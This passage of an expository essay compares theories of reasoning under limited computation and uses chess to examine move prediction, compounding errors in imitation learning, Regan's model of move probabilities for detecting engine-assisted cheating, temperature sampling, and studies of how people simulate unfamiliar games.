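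The theory also covers a decision that a logically omniscient agent can't make consistently. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. If an omniscient agent knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second instead. If it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the first. An agent that meets the two requirements learns to take the first option and to expect 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a payoff of 1 is off by 1 whenever the agent tests it, because the agent tests it by taking the second option, which then pays 0.

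Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computationally bounded agents can meet both requirements relative to a suitable set of efficiently computable hypotheses. If some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, such an agent learns to earn at least that much on average, so in the limit it avoids Dutch books. Like logical induction, the theory doesn't constrain any single decision, so an agent could choose foolishly for a million rounds before it began to learn.

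It also considers only the current round's reward, even when the choice affects later rounds. To use it to play chess, we would have to treat choosing a whole policy as one decision, or give each move its own reward.

A weak player could follow this theory without assigning probabilities to Kasparov's moves. If someone kept offering him bets on Kasparov and on RYK, he would learn which bets paid. If he also bet on single moves, the theory would not require the two kinds of bet to agree until someone offered him an option that profited from the difference. In the two-move game, a package of bets guaranteed a profit of 0.43. If he could always choose that package, he would have to learn to earn at least 0.43 a round.

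### Comparison

Only the priors over complete theories, once finished, give every possible game a probability and make the forecast of the result equal the sum.

| Theory | What receives a number | Guaranteed relations, and when | Is there an algorithm? | Beliefs about moves and results, but not whole games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior over complete theories | Every sentence | All logical relations, but only in the limit | No exact one; slow approximations exist | Ruled out in the limit; possible in an approximation |
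| Optimal estimators | Each question in a chosen distribution | Calibration and sums of a few terms, on average as questions grow | For some problems; others need hints | Allowed; accurate only for typical questions |
| Heuristic estimators | A quantity, given a list of arguments | Linearity, respect for proofs and unpredictable errors, if anyone can achieve them | None known that meets all the aims | Allowed; independent by default |
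| Bounded inductive rationality | The reward of the chosen option | No average overestimation; hypotheses that promise more must fail their tests, in the long run | Yes | Allowed; the agent may have no odds on moves |
| Logical induction | Every sentence, every day | Short constraints, in the limit | Yes, but far too slow to use | Allowed on any given day |
| Pseudo-distributions | Products of at most *d* variables | Sums, and squares with non-negative averages, at once | Yes, in time that grows roughly as *n*<sup>*d*</sup> | Allowed; no real distribution need fit |

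## What happens when move-by-move prediction is tested in play?

Small error rates add up over a game, as they did with RYK's blunders. A player with a 5% chance of a serious error on each of 40 moves makes at least one such error in about 87% of games, and two or more in about 60%.

Even much rarer errors matter over a whole tournament. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2012), in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, points out that one blunder in 200 moves can ruin a player's tournament, even if the player is reliable on the other 99.5%. At that rate, a player has an 84% chance of blundering at least once in nine games of 40 moves.

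Small losses accumulate in the same way. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) used chess programs to estimate how many points players give away through their moves, counting a win as one point. Magnus Carlsen gave away 0.41 points per game in his world championship matches, or less than 0.008 per move. William Steinitz, the first official champion, gave away 1.3 points per game, or about 0.031 per move. The total can exceed 1 because opponents give points back. A difference of less than 0.024 per move added up to nearly a whole point per game.

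### How small differences in odds add up

Differences between two sets of odds also accumulate. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q the predicted one, it is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. By the chain rule, a game's probability is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per move. Writing *h*<sub>k</sub> for the history before move *k*,

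D(P ‖ Q) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> E<sub>P</sub>[ D(P(· | *h*<sub>k</sub>) ‖ Q(· | *h*<sub>k</sub>)) ].

Suppose a player chooses between two moves at every turn, each with probability 0.5, while a predictor gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.02 per move and 1.63 over 80 moves. If you saw one move and had to guess whether it came from the player or from a program sampling moves from the predictor's probabilities, you would be right 55% of the time. After 80 moves, you would be right more than 80% of the time.

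Games can differ a lot without the results differing at all, since the two moves may be equally good. But by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D means that the probabilities of any event, such as a win, differ by at most √(D/2). In this example, that limit is 0.10 for a single move and 0.90 for 80 moves, so a good match on single moves guarantees almost nothing about how close the win probabilities are over 80 moves.

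### When one mistake leads to another

The arithmetic so far assumes that a player's errors are independent. An imitator may do worse than the arithmetic predicts, because a mistake can take it into positions the expert never reached, where it has no examples to follow. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

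*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if an imitator disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert meets, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then the imitator's total penalty over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *T*<sup>2</sup>ε. The bound contains *T*<sup>2</sup> because the imitator has about *T* chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can make up to *T* steps go badly.

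They also give a formula from Matti Kääriäinen for a case where this growth occurs. The formula applies to a program that must repeat the same symbol, 0 or 1, by copying the previous one, and that miscopies with probability ε. After one mistake, the program keeps copying the wrong symbol until it makes another.

| Length | Error rate per copy | Expected mistakes if someone corrects each symbol | Expected mistakes if it copies its own output |
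|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 1% | 0.8 | 20.4 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 15.6 |
| 80 | 5% | 4 | 35.5 |

At an error rate of 1%, doubling the length more than triples the mistakes. At 5%, mistakes grow more slowly because the program is soon wrong about half the time and can't get much worse.

The loss grows only linearly if the expert could recover from any mistake with an added loss of at most *u*. The total extra loss is then at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches. To lower that rate, Ross and colleagues let the imitator act, ask the expert what he would have done in each situation it reached, add his answers to the training data and train again. They tested this on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. To apply it to RYK, someone would have to show Kasparov the bad positions RYK gets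 into and ask how he would play them.

### What an imitator needs to avoid this

A chess game has only one result, so an imitator can't lose a point for each mistake. One way to test an imitator is to have it name its own choice before each move by an expert who always plays the same move in the same position. If they agree throughout a game, the imitator would have played the same game and got the same result. The imitator's chance of winning is lower than the expert's by at most the probability that they disagree at least once. If they disagree on 1% of moves, the difference over 40 moves is at most 40 percentage points.

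This bound still grows with the length of the game. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the dependence on length by changing how the imitator learns. It considers a list of *N* candidate policies and chooses the one that gives the observed games the highest probability. This controls the chance of a disagreement anywhere in a game, instead of the average rate per move. Until the two disagree they reach the same positions, so that chance is the same whichever of them is playing. If *R* is the most a game can be worth and the imitator has seen *n* games, then with probability 1 − δ its loss is at most

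8*R* × ln(2*N*/δ) / *n*.

With a million candidates, 10,000 games and 95% confidence, that is 1.4 percentage points of winning chance, whether the games last 40 moves or 400.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- One of the candidates is the expert's own policy.
- The total reward has a fixed limit, as in chess. If every step can earn its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to the length.
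- The imitator uses one set of parameters throughout the game. If it learns a separate policy for each move number, the number of combinations multiplies with every move, and the loss grows with the length again.

If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the loss can still be independent of length, but it shrinks more slowly, and a hundred times as many games may reduce it only tenfold. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators' shortfall didn't grow with task length.

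Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that the expert's policy is among the candidates and measured error by comparing distributions over whole sequences. Even if one candidate has an error of only ε<sup>2</sup>, training on single steps can produce a policy whose error is roughly ε<sup>2</sup> times the sequence length. Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem in some cases. Other methods can avoid it, but they take too much computation. For one simple class of models, they prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can completely prevent the error from growing with length.

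A weak player trying to imitate Kasparov is in this last situation. He could study thousands of Kasparov's games, but no policy he can carry out would match Kasparov's play.

### Regan's odds for every legal move

Regan's model comes closer to a champion's odds because it gets its chess knowledge from an engine, a program that evaluates positions by searching. Regan developed it to detect players who secretly use a computer. For each legal move *i*, the engine gives the difference in value, *x*<sub>i</sub>, between that move and the best one. Large differences count for less if one side is already well ahead. The model then sets

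*z*<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> / *s*)<sup>*c*</sup> and *p*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the best move, chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Players with a lower *s* are more sensitive to small differences in value. Players with a higher *c* are more consistent, meaning that they make fewer large mistakes.

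For example, suppose a position has three legal moves, the best one and two that are worse by 0.13 and 0.52 of a pawn. Take *c* to be 0.5 for illustration. If *s* is 0.13, which is typical of players rated about 2050, the moves get probabilities of 65%, 31% and 4%. If *s* is 0.065, close to the lowest value for the best players, they get 73%, 27% and less than 0.5%.

To fit the model, Regan collected games in which both players were rated within about 10 points of a round number, from 1600 up to 2700. He left out the first eight moves, repetitions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. For each rating level, he chose *s* and *c* so that the model matched how often players in the real games chose the engine's top move and how much value they lost on average. Both parameters change steadily with rating, so he can also estimate a player's rating from their moves.

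One test came from the 2010 Chess Olympiad, after an accomplice confessed to helping a player cheat in four games. On the 71 moves Regan examined from those games, the model predicted that someone with the player's rating would match the engine 60.1% of the time, give or take 10.7 points. The player actually matched it 71.8% of the time. In his other five games, he matched it less often than predicted.

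The ratings Regan calculates from moves also show how much strong players gain by thinking. At the 2012 World Blitz championship, where players had three minutes each plus two seconds per move, the players' average rating was 2715, but their moves were typical of someone rated 2135. By the Elo formula, a player 580 points stronger should score about 97%. This supports the earlier suggestion that Kasparov would beat a copy of himself that sampled its moves from his first impressions.

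### Good averages from bad forecasts

Regan's model always gives the engine's top-ranked move the highest probability, even for weak players who would fall into a trap. To fix this, he built a new version that also uses how each move's value changes as the engine searches deeper, so the most probable move can be one that looks good at first but turns out badly. He fitted this version to 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050. In his blog post *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), he reports that it matched the overall frequencies five to ten times as closely as the old version.

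But it gave almost no probability to some moves that people often play. These are the figures for four of Black's moves in one position that 911 games had reached.

| Black's move | How often players chose it | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to b6 | 75.0% | 34.8% | 56.8% |
| Rook to d8 | 10.3% | 7.5% | 0.000001% |
| Knight to d5 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 0.000001% |
| Knight to g4 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.2% |

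The new version is better on the commonest move and on the move nobody played. But a forecaster who gives a move a probability of 0.000001% gets 26.6 bits of surprise when someone plays it. Over the 789 games in which Black chose one of the first three moves, the old version averages 1.8 bits and the new one 4.3. (Many players know this position from earlier games, so neither version had a fair chance of predicting it well.)

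Regan compares this to timing 200 runners with 50 broken stopwatches, each stuck at a different time. If you pick a watch at random for each runner, the times you record may have the right average and spread, although no watch measured anything.

In *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), Regan describes a test of individual forecasts. Suppose a model gives the moves in each of 1,000 positions probabilities of 65%, 31% and 4%. If these are right, the average probability given to the moves players choose should be about 0.65<sup>2</sup> + 0.31<sup>2</sup> + 0.04<sup>2</sup> = 0.52. If the average is 0.45, the players are less predictable than the model implies. The model has known biases, including errors in its estimates of how often players choose particular inferior moves. Regan hopes to correct these biases and then use the test in reverse, treating a bad fit as evidence that a player's moves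 aren't human.

A program that drew its moves from Regan's odds for champions should lose about as much value per move as champions do, at least in positions like those in the training games. It would be much stronger than RYK, because the odds depend on an engine's evaluations, and a weak player couldn't produce them without one.

### Sampling a move or playing the likeliest one

A program that has learned to predict moves can play them at different frequencies from those it predicts by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature, and dividing by the sum of the results. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, as RYK does, while a temperature near 0 makes the program nearly always play the most likely move. Suppose a good move has probability 0.9 and a bad one 0.1 at every turn. Over 40 moves, the program makes four errors on average at temperature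 1, about half an error at temperature 0.5, and almost none at temperatures near 0.

*Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models trained on human games. When sampled at low temperatures, the models played better than the players they had learned from. If different players make mistakes in different positions, the most likely move is often the correct one, because most players find it.

The left/right example shows when this should work. If a model learns from players who go right 10% of the time without knowing whether that move is brilliant, the players win 46.8% of their games, and so does a model that samples from its predictions. A model that always plays the most likely move goes left and wins 50%, so it beats the players it learned from. If the model learns from the expert instead, its predictions and most likely move are the same as before, so it still wins 50%, but the expert wins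 54%. Low temperature removes random errors, but it also removes rare moves that the expert chose for good reasons.

Always playing the likeliest move can also make a common error more frequent. If 60% of players fall into a trap, a model that samples moves as often as players choose them falls into it 60% of the time, while one that always plays the likeliest move falls into it every time.

These experiments come closest to testing RYK. But in the thought experiment, Yudkowsky was predicting someone much stronger than himself from his own weak understanding of chess, whereas the models learned from many real games and surpassed the players they had learned from. *Transcendence* attributes the improvement to the removal of errors, and presents no evidence that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. So the results support the claim that sampling from predictions wastes some of the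 predictor's knowledge, but they don't show that a weak predictor can reach a champion's strength by choosing the most likely move.

### Do an engine's evaluations fit together?

Engines also make separate judgments that ought to agree. Ismail calls an engine dynamically consistent if its evaluation is the same before and after a move. If it gives White an expected score of 0.60 with his best move, it should give him the same score after he plays that move. Ismail considers such consistency practically impossible for a finite machine in many real games. After the move, an engine that searches to a fixed depth can search one move further into the game than before.

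An engine's evaluation of the same position can change as it searches deeper. In one of Regan's examples, the engine Stockfish 7 compared a queen move and a rook move for Black. At a depth of 12, it rated the rook move better by 0.32 of a pawn. At a depth of 18, it rated the queen move better by 0.14, and at 21 it rated them equal. In Regan's tests, different engines chose the same move only 75% to 80% of the time.

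Inconsistency in an engine's evaluations can show that it is weaker than the player it is evaluating. If the evaluations were consistent, a player could never raise the value of his position by moving, because the value before the move would already assume his best choice. His total losses over a game therefore could not be negative. In Ismail's data on games between engines, the strongest version of Stockfish had average losses of −0.29 points per game. Ismail concludes that it was better than the engines evaluating its moves. Similarly, a weak player who rated each position in Kasparov's games would probably find that Kasparov's position improved after moves the weak player had thought were mistakes.

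Consistency alone doesn't make an engine accurate. An engine that gave both sides an expected score of 0.5 in every position would be consistent until the game ended, but it wouldn't help a player choose a move. A consistency check can prove that some evaluation is wrong without showing which one. The same is true when rollouts disagree with a player's forecast of the result.

### Judging a game before playing it

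Yudkowsky could use Kasparov's record to predict the result, but people often have to judge a game without any record. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 484 people descriptions of unfamiliar board games. Most of the 121 games were variants of noughts and crosses. In one, a player needed four in a row on a 10 × 10 board, and diagonals didn't count. Some participants estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player, while others judged how much fun the game would be. They had to think about each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on an empty board.

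Zhang and colleagues explained the forecasts with a model that plays a few imaginary games against itself. It looks only one move ahead and gives each empty square a value of

2<sup>1 − *d*</sup> + 2<sup>*a*</sup> + 2<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *d* is the distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1, *a* is the length of the row the move would make, and *b* depends on the length of the opponent's row it would block. The odds of choosing one square over another are *e* raised to the difference in their values. If everything else is equal, a move that makes three in a row is worth 8 − 4 = 4 more than one that makes two, so the model prefers it by about 55 to 1.

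The model averaged the results of 20 simulated games. It abandoned many of them partway and counted those as draws. Its forecasts explained 86% of the variation in people's average forecasts across games. Few participants seemed to imagine as many as 20 games, since almost none cleared the board and started again more than five times.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the study to more than 1,000 participants and estimated how many simulations each person ran from how much people's forecasts disagreed. If the first player's true chance of winning is 70%, six simulations give an estimate with a standard error of 19 percentage points, while 100 give one of about 5 points. The spread of forecasts best fitted five to seven simulations per person.

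| How the simulated players choose moves | Variation in people's forecasts explained |
|---|---|
| One move ahead, with some randomness | 81% |
| About five moves ahead, with better evaluations | 65% |
| Long searches using random rollouts | 60% |
| One move ahead, without randomness | 53% |
| Entirely at random | 47% |

The forecasts were noisy enough that no model could be expected to explain much more than 82%. The simple model was also about 700 times faster than the one that looked five moves ahead.

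People's forecasts were reasonable as well as quick. Collins and colleagues could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, and those estimates explained 62% of the variation in people's forecasts. When 302 other people played 41 of the games, including ordinary noughts and crosses, the simple model's simulations explained 72% of the variation in the actual results, about as much as people's forecasts did.

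The simple model also predicted the players' moves better than the alternatives. On a typical move, it gave the player's choice about 1.7 times the probability that the five-move model did, assuming natural logarithms. Over a whole match, which averaged between five and six moves, the ratio was about 17. The simple model did less well on games in which making a row loses.

Another 314 people watched parts of these games and gave odds on the next move. The simple model matched their odds most closely. The five-move model matched them less closely than a model of random play did, even though it had matched people's forecasts of the result more closely.

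People also seemed to use this kind of forecast to make decisions during play. Players asked for a draw 142 times, and their opponents accepted 83 of these offers. The opponents' choices depended on how much they could expect to gain from their current position, as estimated by the model's simulations. They were somewhat more willing to play on if the game was fun.

In these experiments, people's forecasts of the result were consistent with imagining a small number of games between players of roughly beginner skill. Yudkowsky couldn't have made his forecast against Kasparov this way, because if he drew Kasparov's moves from his own odds, he would be imagining RYK. Collins and colleagues leave open whether their simple rules for valuing moves would extend to chess.
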